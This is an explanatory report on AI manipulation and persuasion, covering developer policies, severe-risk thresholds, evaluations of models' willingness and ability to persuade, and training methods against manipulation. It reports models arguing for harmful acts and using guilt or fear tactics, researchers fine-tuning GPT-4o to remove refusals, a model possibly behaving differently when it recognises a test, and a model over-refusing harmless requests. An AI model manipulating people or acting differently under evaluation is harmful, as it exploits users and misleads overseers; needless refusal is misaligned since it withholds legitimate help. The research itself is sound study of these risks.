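Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Its rule on manipulation is closer to the philosophers' definitions. Claude may try to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so an accurate warning to a smoker would be acceptable. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

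Anthropic also tells Claude that it is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. This warning sign resembles Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence and is equally poor at detecting nagging.

These honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. A one-sided essay that a user has requested doesn't count as a lie, because Claude and the user both know it is one-sided. The rules don't cover whether Claude should help a user influence somebody else, which Anthropic wants Claude to decide by weighing harms and benefits. Claude could therefore help a researcher compile a report on manipulation tactics but should refuse to help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

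Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI about what a business may not do to its own users. A business can turn off Claude's default of giving balanced views, for instance to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice, but it can't have Claude manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions. Under this rule, the bank's chatbot should refuse to invent the Friday deadline even if the bank instructs it to in the system prompt.

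Anthropic's Usage Policy, like OpenAI's, binds customers. It used to ban campaign and lobbying content generally, but since September 2025 it has prohibited political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters. A campaign can now use Claude to help write an honest leaflet, but not to send each voter a message based on a personal profile.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy focuses on deception. It bars fraud, impersonation and misleading claims about government or democratic processes when the user means to deceive. It doesn't separately ban political persuasion or tailoring a message to a group, so an honest campaign letter to young renters seems acceptable. The policy is a rule for customers, and it gives less guidance than OpenAI's or Anthropic's specification on how a model should conduct a persuasive conversation.

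### Thresholds for severe risk

Developers also publish frameworks for the most serious dangers their models might create. These frameworks set levels of ability at which the company must do more to protect the public, but they don't tell the model how to answer a request. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) includes such a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings over the course of interactions, and if this results in more expected harm, on a severe scale, than without generative AI.

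Google tests models for early signs of this ability and sets an alert threshold below the level. Once a model reaches the level, staff develop safeguards such as safety fine-tuning, monitoring and account moderation. They then test the safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve before Google releases the model outside the company. The level is defined by ability, so a model that refuses every manipulative request can still reach it. Its refusals then count as part of the protection.

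Google calls this level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends protecting the model's parameters from theft, and version 3.1 raised the recommended standard to cover insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It does not recommend stricter security, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. For chemical and biological threats, but not for manipulation, Google also tracks a lower level of ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

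Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, so the level mainly addresses people who exploit a persuasive model. A model that manipulated users because of its own tendencies would fit better under Google's separate category for misaligned models, which focuses on whether a model could undermine human control. Google may also judge a release acceptable partly because competitors already offer similar models with few safeguards. This is reasonable for judging the risk that one company adds, but it could let every company justify its releases by citing the others.

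Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law on the most advanced models, which requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation isn't on the list, so a campaign that misled millions of voters would not by itself count as catastrophic.

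### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each category had levels from low to critical, and OpenAI could not release a model rated above medium after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its main model in 2024, as borderline medium for persuasion. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

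OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion no longer met the criteria of its revised framework, which covers only severe harm. The company defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It said it would continue to handle political manipulation through the Model Spec and its usage policies, and to investigate influence operations.

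Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The change does leave a gap, because the Model Spec covers how a model should behave and investigations begin only after release. Neither commits OpenAI to delay or restrict a model if tests show it has become much better at changing minds.

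An AI safety researcher who spoke to *Fortune* anonymously defended the decision, arguing that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with persuasion because it is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give each side some support. The models were more persuasive than human experts, but nothing the researchers measured came near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

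The difficulty of testing seems a weaker reason to drop the category. Google faces the same difficulty but keeps an exploratory level that it expects to revise. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation for its most capable models in Europe. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the document for risks from frontier capabilities, separate from the Model Spec.

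### One request under each set of rules

A campaign consultant might ask a model for messages that will frighten undecided voters into supporting Candidate X. He might want an accurate warning about hospital closures for all of them, or the same warning tailored to the money worries of those aged 18 to 25. He might also want to claim falsely that the rival plans to abolish pensions.

| Rules | Accurate, for all undecided voters | Accurate, tailored to ages 18–25 | False claim about pensions |
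|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban unlikely to apply | Ban unlikely to apply | Deceptive, but banned only if the other conditions are met, including likely significant harm |
| OpenAI, behaviour specification | Unclear | Decline and offer a general version | Decline if tailored; otherwise less clear |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as campaigning |
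| Anthropic, constitution and Usage Policy | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited as voter targeting | Prohibited as deceptive |
| Google, Prohibited Use Policy | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited as deceptive |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule forbids the first version, because undecided voters are not a demographic group in the usual sense. The rule mentions individuals and demographic groups, but OpenAI's explanation of it refers more broadly to messages for specific audiences. A labeller who followed the rule's wording might accept the request, while one who followed the explanation would reject it. If both worked on the same training set, the model would learn from contradictory examples.

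Article 5 has little effect on the consultant because a changed vote is hard to describe as significant harm. Privacy World describes that harm as physical, psychological or financial. A false message that frightened diabetics out of collecting their insulin would be a stronger case for applying Article 5, regardless of its effect on the election. A company that sold a chatbot specifically to win over undecided voters would also have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027.

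Google's severe-risk level would matter to the staff deciding whether to release the model if tests had shown that the model could systematically change voters' behaviour on a large enough scale to cause severe harm. The level wouldn't affect the consultant's request.

The consultant could also ask for a short, worrying article about hospital closures without stating his purpose. A model trained on any of these rules would probably write it, since the article is accurate and could be for a local newspaper. Only the usage policies would still apply, and to enforce them the company would have to find out that he had sent the article to voters.

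## Measuring willingness, ability and effect on people

A developer that trains a model not to manipulate people needs to find out what the training changed. It may have changed the model's willingness, which is how often it attempts harmful persuasion in given conditions, or its ability, which is how well it can persuade or manipulate when it tries. A change in either could alter the model's effect, which is the measured change in people's beliefs or actions.

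Suppose a bank's chatbot manipulates customers in 20 of every 1,000 conversations, and one attempt in ten changes a customer's decision, so two decisions change. Halving either the chatbot's willingness to manipulate or its ability would reduce that to one, so counting only changed decisions wouldn't show which had been halved. But if someone later found instructions that made the chatbot manipulate customers in every conversation, the less willing version would change 100 decisions per 1,000 conversations, and the less able version would change 50.

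Fine-tuning most directly changes a model's willingness to persuade harmfully and can leave its ability almost unchanged, so a test of willingness is the best first check on a training run. Developers also need ability tests to judge what could happen if the training failed. The effect on people also depends on the person, the topic and what else the person has read, and only experiments with people can measure it.

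### Willingness to argue for harmful acts

The Attempt to Persuade evaluation measures willingness by counting a model's attempts at persuasion, whether or not they succeed. Kowal, Timm and colleagues argued in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) that a message that fails with one listener may work on another. Counting attempts also avoids exposing real people to messages such as a recruitment pitch for a terrorist group.

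The evaluation uses 600 statements, divided equally between six categories:

- harmless facts, such as light travelling faster than sound
- harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie
- controversial views, such as vaccination being a personal choice
- conspiracy theories
- statements that would weaken human control of AI, such as a demand for full access to a computer system
- plainly harmful acts, such as abducting people for ransom

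The model under test is told to persuade a user of one statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. They exchange messages for three rounds, and an evaluator model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. A separate check identifies refusals. In the main runs, GPT-4o both played the user and labelled the messages.

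Every model argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for the controversial views and conspiracy theories. The models' first replies differed much more when a statement recommended a plainly harmful act.

| Models tested in 2025 | First reply on plainly harmful acts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Argued for most kinds of act |
| GPT-4o | Argued for the act in most cases |
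| Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Argued for the act in about 30% of cases |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused on human trafficking, but argued for physical violence on over 15% of topics |
| Qwen3-32B | Often replied without either refusing or persuading |
| o3, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet | Refused almost always |

GPT-4o's refusals depended heavily on the form of the request. It argued for 59 of the 100 harmful acts but refused every request for help in carrying out the same acts. This is probably because its safety training contained many requests for help with crimes and few for arguments in favour of them. The researchers also changed the system prompt between the two tests, which may account for some of the difference.

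They then fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove its safeguards. Its refusal rates on five kinds of harmful act fell from between 9% and 39% to between 0% and 2%. The altered model argued for at least 93% of the acts of each kind. The original model was evidently able to write the arguments it had refused to write.

The plainly harmful acts are the most useful part of the evaluation for safety training. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to argue a controversial case on request, so a high score on controversial views isn't necessarily a fault. The evaluation treats a calm, accurate argument the same as a fabricated one, so it measures willingness to persuade people towards a harmful end, not willingness to manipulate them.

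### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the table, and some of the replacements did much better. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that they had disclosed their results to Google, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from FAR.AI, the research organisation that developed the evaluation, also reports large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

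*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the evaluation, without a jailbreak.

These results suggest that a developer can reduce willingness within months, but may lose the gain when it releases its next model. They don't establish that fine-tuning caused the changes, since a company can also add filters. Because FAR.AI has published the evaluation, a company could train its model on these statements. A low score would then be weaker evidence of how the model handles other requests.

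Small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may still be as compliant as the older ones. In *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs*, a student project from early 2026, Begmuratov tested four such models on 100 conspiracy statements and found that they argued for 85–100% of them. Begmuratov also observed that safety training worked less well in small models when the conversation was in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text.

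### Willingness to use unfair tactics

A model can accept a reasonable task and then manipulate someone to carry it out. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a framework that tests both which tasks a model accepts and which tactics it then uses. It contains 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the tasks, and human annotators discarded the implausible ones.

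Each task gives the persuader a goal, a background and some facts that the target can't see, such as the true quality of a product. Another model, usually GPT-4o, plays the target and can accept or reject the persuader's request. The conversation ends when the target accepts or after 15 turns. Human annotators recorded whether each of eight models refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the conversations for 15 unethical tactics, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly used).

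Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also one of the eight models tested, refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral 7B accepted most of them. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, refused more often than GPT-4o. When models accepted a task, they relied mainly on deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted few unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it did accept, and Liu and colleagues conclude that refusing bad tasks doesn't predict restraint afterwards. This is plausible, but the comparison between models is shaky. Each model's tactics score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude's comes from a smaller and perhaps unusual set. Claude also judged its own conversations. The annotators found the judge accurate in 92.6% of the assessments they checked, but it could still rate its own style differently from that of other models.

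The neutral tasks provide better evidence, because a model has no reason to refuse them. When the researchers told the persuader about the target's vulnerabilities, Claude's average score rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping. Llama 3.1 8B's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. Pressure, such as a deadline or a penalty for failing, had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, raising its average score across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

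All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The problem they illustrate is still relevant to training. A model trained to refuse scams might still exploit an anxious customer while selling an ordinary product, because the request itself is harmless.

### Experiments with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues measured Gemini 3 Pro's effect on real people in nine studies, published in March 2026. The 10,101 participants came from the UK, the US and India, and the studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while the rest, the control group, read information cards that also favoured one side.

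The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every chat. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and under non-explicit steering they did not.

In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could also ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that could leave them groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could ask for a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

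The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant started on the opposite side from the persuader and crossed the midpoint. If a participant started out neutral or in agreement, they counted the belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

### What the odds ratios mean

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who didn't. If 40 of 100 people sign a petition after chatting with a model, the odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. If 25 of 100 people sign after reading cards, the odds are 25/75, or about 0.33. Dividing 0.67 by 0.33 gives an odds ratio of 2.0, although only 1.6 times as many people signed. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the model did worse than the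 cards.

In the table below, parentheses mark results that did not differ reliably from the cards after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Outcome | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | (1.04) | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | (0.79) |
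| Signing a petition or seeking advice | 1.34 | 1.25 | (1.20) | (1.16) | (1.07) | (1.05) |
| Committing money | (1.25) | (1.25) | 1.52 | 1.38 | (1.16) | (1.02) |

The model generally changed beliefs more than actions. In the policy studies, about 40% of participants signed the petition under explicit steering, compared with 34% of those who read cards. Donations did not reliably increase. In finance, 62% staked some of their extra bonus under explicit steering, compared with 52% in the control group.

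The ratio of 4.76 for finance is high partly because the finance cards were weak. They strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of the relevant participants, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened beliefs slightly less often in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). It was more successful at changing people's minds in finance, where it flipped the beliefs of 65% of those who started on the other side, compared with about half in policy and 55% in health.

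In health, the model did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs under non-explicit steering. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in health safeguards may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the safeguards reduced the model's effect on beliefs by making it less interesting to talk to.

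Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US on nearly every outcome, while UK and US participants differed from each other on only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take action on health and policy, including by giving up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. US participants were more likely than UK participants to strengthen their policy views and to donate.

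The researchers combined the conditions when they compared countries, so these comparisons don't isolate how much more the model influenced people than the cards did. The policies and investment funds also varied by country. Even so, a developer that tested its model only in the UK would have little basis for predicting how people in India would respond.

### More tactics, but not much more effect

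A model judge checked the replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common.

The 8.8% figure matters more for training because the instructions had not asked for any of these tactics. But the model still had a hidden goal, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it manipulates people who ask for ordinary advice. In simulated conversations where the researchers told the model only to help someone reach a decision, the judge found tactics in 1.9% of replies.

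Explicit steering more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics in the policy studies, but it did not reliably change any of the four outcomes compared with non-explicit steering. Across all three subjects, explicit steering had a reliably larger effect in 3 of 12 comparisons, which were strengthened beliefs in finance and both strengthened and flipped beliefs in health. The frequency of manipulative tactics therefore did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people.

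The correlations between individual tactics and changes in belief are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random or correct the correlations for multiple tests. They did assign the steering conditions at random, so comparing those conditions is a better guide to what reducing the tactics might achieve.

Training a model to use fewer of these tactics would reduce process harm, but people might be almost as likely to end up with a belief or purchase that harmed them. One plausible reason is that the model also gave participants ordinary arguments and information, which can be persuasive without such tactics.

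### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability

Testers measure a model's ability by telling it to persuade people and seeing how well it succeeds. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test, which Google used to decide whether the model had reached the company's threshold for severe harm from manipulation. One group of the 610 participants chatted with a model that was told to win them over to a position and given a set of optional manipulative tactics. The other group read cards with common arguments. Google compared the two groups on belief change, donations and petition signatures.

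Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the cards did on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models. It reported that the results were well below its alert threshold, concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the severe-risk level, and judged the model acceptable for release.

Google also measured willingness, using simulated conversations and the records of the human study. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was told to persuade and when it was only supposed to help a user decide, but there was no detectable rise in ability. The severe-risk level depends on ability, so the increase in willingness did not count against the model's release, although Google said it would explore further mitigations.

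The models may have differed in persuasiveness even though the test found no significant difference. Even with 421 people chatting with each model, a true increase from 40% to 45% in the share who changed their minds would be statistically significant only about three times in ten. Google's test was better suited to detecting a large jump in ability, which is arguably what a severe-risk threshold is for.

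It's harder to infer the risk of severe harm in high-stakes settings from results on petitions and small donations, so Google's staff had to rely on their own judgement. The test could also underestimate ability if safety training made Gemini less persuasive than it could be. A determined attacker could fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or try many sets of instructions and keep the most effective.

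Akbulut and colleagues' larger study used the same approach to measure Gemini 3 Pro's influence on financial and health decisions. It found that results on one topic did not reliably predict results on another. Developers who base a release decision mainly on tests involving petitions and donations could therefore miss that a model is unusually good at influencing investors.

Outside testers also gave an early version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Google says few replies were overtly harmful. This is hard to reconcile with Kowal and colleagues' finding that the model complied with almost any request to persuade. The tests may have used very different prompts, and an automated classifier might not flag a polite, well-organised case for joining an extremist group as overtly harmful. Readers therefore can't learn much from a willingness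 score unless they know what the testers asked for and what they counted as a failure.

### How far to trust model judges

Most of these willingness scores depend on a model judge. Kowal and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three researchers who labelled whether each message in a sample was an attempt at persuasion. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the researchers on 84% of the messages, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here would be about 53%, so kappa is (0.84 - 0.53)/(1 - 0.53), or 0.66. Kappa was 0.55 for the plainly harmful acts.

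The choice of judge also changed the scores. When five models labelled the same conversations about harmful acts, their estimates of how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion ranged from 56% to 65%. By every estimate, GPT-4o did so often. But a developer that switched judges between two training runs could mistake a difference of several percentage points caused by the switch for an improvement.

Judges are much worse at grading the strength of an attempt. The researchers told models to persuade at intensity levels from 1 to 100, then asked GPT-4o to identify the level. It was correct about 2% of the time and chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. This is a good reason to distrust finely graded manipulation scores.

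Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples that experts had labelled. Of the replies it flagged, 93% contained the tactic, and it caught 94% of the replies that did. On a set of borderline replies, it matched the human labels only 57% of the time. The researchers had chosen these replies because an earlier version of the judge had flagged them, so they were much harder to classify than replies in a typical conversation.

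The experts and ordinary participants didn't agree with each other either. On a small sample of borderline replies, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary participants was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople do. It could also mean that the definitions don't settle the borderline cases, in which case a better judge wouldn't help much.

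A judge's errors distort the measured rate of manipulation more when manipulation is rare. Suppose a judge flags 94% of manipulative replies and 5% of harmless ones, which is roughly what the results on clear examples imply. If 40 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, the judge will flag about 38 of them and 48 of the 960 harmless ones. The measured rate will be 8.6%, more than twice the true rate of 4%. If 300 of the 1,000 replies are manipulative, the measured rate will be about 32%, which is close to the true 30%. The 30.3% for explicit steering is therefore probably more reliable than the 8.8% for non-explicit steering. A developer whose training has made manipulation rare would need people to check a sample of the flagged replies.

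### Simulated users and artificial conditions

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to manipulation, but models behave differently with them. Akbulut and colleagues' judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated users under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than double the rates for real participants. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since the researchers could tell the model to be more aggressive when no real person was involved.

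Even replacing one simulated user with another can change the measured refusal rate. In the Attempt to Persuade evaluation, GPT-4o refused to argue for harmful acts in 28% of cases when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A developer can still use simulated users to compare two versions of its model if it keeps the same simulated user and judge.

Simulated users are much less suitable for measuring effect. Liu and colleagues had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how effectively persuaders influenced simulated targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.78 and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 2.66. The judge and the targets were both models, so these scores may show which persuader wrote more convincing messages, but not how many people would have believed them.

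Experiments with people are also artificial, so their results could overstate or understate a model's influence outside the laboratory. The campaign groups, funds and supplements in Akbulut and colleagues' studies did not exist, and participants in the policy studies couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. They risked no more than a small bonus. People may change their minds about an unfamiliar supplement more easily than about a medicine they have taken for years. But a real manipulator might know a victim's debts or fears, which could make the influence stronger than in the laboratory.

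The conversations were also short, and the researchers measured beliefs and actions straight afterwards. In the 2026 experiments comparing models with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that little of the models' effect on policy views remained after five to ten months. A single session also can't show how a companion chatbot affects a lonely user who talks to it every evening for a year. Longer simulations don't easily fill this gap. Kowal and colleagues found that persuasion attempts became less common over ten rounds as the conversations drifted off topic.

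Finally, a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Google tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could work out details of its own situation and use them to reach a goal, and the model solved 3 of 11 challenges. Some of these required it to find and change its own settings, which is probably harder than noticing that a supplement study looks contrived. A model that noticed the test might refuse more often than it would with real customers, or comply more readily because nobody could get hurt. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with harmful acts, they told it that it was in a research study, and it still refused every request. That is reassuring about one older model, but a developer would learn more by comparing test results with a sample of real conversations after release.

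## Training a model to refuse or redirect manipulative requests

Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot for text messages that will shame his sister Ruth into lending him £2,000. He mentions that his car has broken down and that he could repay £200 a month. Ruth will never talk to the model, so training can protect her only by changing what the model gives Daniel.

The model could refuse: "I won't write messages meant to shame your sister into a loan." Or it could offer a fair alternative: "Ruth, my car has broken down and I'm short of money. Could you lend me £2,000? I could pay back £200 a month. If you'd rather not, I'll understand." Developers have several methods for making these replies more likely than the shaming messages, all of which use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The methods differ mainly in how the developer tells a good reply from a bad one.

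### Demonstrations of refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on manipulative requests paired with written refusals. The model learns to imitate the refusals and receives no reward. Staff or contractors write the requests or collect them from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad replies. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest giving red teamers specific targets, such as getting a model to gaslight someone or spread exaggerated fears.

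The model may learn the wrong lesson from its training examples. If every training request containing the word "shame" ends in a refusal, the model may turn away a psychology student who asks how shame works. It may also help Daniel if he asks for messages that "remind Ruth what kind of sister she's been", because the request doesn't contain that word. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused practical help with crimes that it would readily argue for, which looks like a similar gap.

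Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's pre-release tests, describes a similar accident. Early in training, the model refused too many harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts that contained images and corrected it in later training. Anthropic doesn't attribute the problem to demonstrations, and a badly chosen reward could cause the same problem. OpenAI likewise warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in new situations.

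One remedy is to train on pairs of similar requests that need different replies. Daniel's request could be paired with one from a woman who wants to tell her brother, truthfully, that his unpaid loan has left her behind on the rent. Another is to show good and bad replies to the same request. OpenAI's behaviour specification does this to explain its rules to readers, usually with borderline prompts. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply starts on the plan, and the bad one asks the user to justify the business ethically. A fine-tuning team could write similar pairs for persuasion, so that the model learns to avoid both manipulation and moralizing.

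### Critique and revision against written principles

Writing thousands of good replies by hand is slow. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, has a model write many of the replies using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. The developer starts with a model trained to be helpful but given little safety training, so it writes Daniel's shaming messages. The developer asks the model to criticise its reply against a principle, such as not helping one person put unfair pressure on another. The critique might be that one message claims their mother would be disgusted with Ruth, which is meant to shame her and may be false. The model rewrites the reply, perhaps several times. The developer then trains a model on Daniel's original request paired with the last revision.

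The second stage uses reinforcement learning. A model compares two replies to the same request and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices train a reward model, in place of some of the human rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected. In the original version, people still ranked replies for helpfulness.

The constitution is easier to inspect than the tastes of 40 contractors. But the model that applies the principles may fail to detect what is wrong with a reply. It could delete the line about their mother's disgust and keep "I'm sure Mum would have wanted you to help", which works in much the same way. If nobody checks the revisions, the developer will train the next model to prefer a more polite kind of shaming. El-Sayed and colleagues hope instead that critiques from AI systems will expose manipulation too subtle for an unaided person to spot. Akbulut and colleagues'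 judge was unreliable on borderline replies, so developers need to test whether such critiques work for each tactic.

### Rewards built from explicit rules

A rule-based reward breaks the developer's policy into small yes-or-no checks. A model judge applies the checks to each reply, a formula converts the answers into points, and the developer adds the points to the score from an ordinary reward model that measures helpfulness. The developer needs requests, the checks, and a modest set of sample replies to set how many points each check is worth. OpenAI researchers published a version of the method in 2024.

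An invented rubric for Daniel's request might look like this:

| Check | Points | Refusal | Fair message | Shaming messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shames, threatens or misleads Ruth | -4 | 0 | 0 | -4 |
| States the request and the repayment terms accurately | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Leaves Ruth free to say no | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Makes clear to Daniel that it won't shame her | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Lectures Daniel | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
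| Total | | +1 | +4 | -4 |

The fair message gets its fourth point only if the model also tells Daniel that it has written a direct request instead.

Suppose the ordinary reward model gives 0 to the refusal, 2 to the fair message and 5 to the shaming messages, because the shaming messages are what Daniel asked for. The combined scores are then 1, 6 and 1. Training will favour the fair message, but it will reward shaming Ruth as much as refusing. This matters for requests that have no fair version, such as one for fake customer testimonials, because the model can only refuse or comply. The developer would need a larger penalty, such as -8 instead of -4, which would lower the shaming messages' combined score to -3.

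Staff can change a check in the rubric or its weight without paying people to rank thousands of replies again. However, a model trained on the checks will learn to meet their wording without serving their purpose. For example, "Of course you can say no, I'm used to it" leaves Ruth free to refuse but makes her feel guilty for refusing. Someone has to notice such replies and rewrite the rubric.

The rubric also has to define when an appeal to guilt is fair. If Daniel lent Ruth money when she lost her job, a judge that counts every guilt appeal as manipulation would deduct four points from a message that mentions the loan. A more careful judge would check whether the message invents or exaggerates what Ruth owes him, but it could determine this only if Daniel had told the model the truth.

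### Training a model to reason over the policy

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in late 2024, trains them to use that reasoning to apply the developer's written policy. It has four main steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A model judge, which also has the policy, discards examples that apply it badly.
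3. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes a model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers.

For Daniel's request, the reasoning might establish that the messages are for a third person, that they are meant to persuade through shame, and that asking for a loan is acceptable. A model that has learned to check these points is more likely to recognize the manipulation in "remind Ruth what kind of sister she's been" than one that has only copied refusals.

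A model trained this way will inherit any ambiguity in the policy. OpenAI's rule on political manipulation, for instance, does not make clear whether undecided voters count as a protected group, and a model could reason carefully and reach either answer. The judge's mistakes also pass into the training data. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution".

More reasoning doesn't guarantee a safer answer. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which asking models to think step by step about sensitive subjects made harmful replies more likely. Those models were much weaker and weren't trained with deliberative alignment, but Anthropic's results for newer models are also mixed. On a harder set of harmful requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmless replies 99.05% of the time by default and 98.19% when it reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5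 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests that came with long explanations, 5.32% compared with 11.69% by default. Neither of Anthropic's comparisons tests deliberative alignment itself.

### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Training that treats each request as either acceptable or forbidden fits Daniel's case badly, because he has chosen an unfair way to pursue a legitimate aim. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that scores the safety of what the model writes, so the model can help with the acceptable part of a request.

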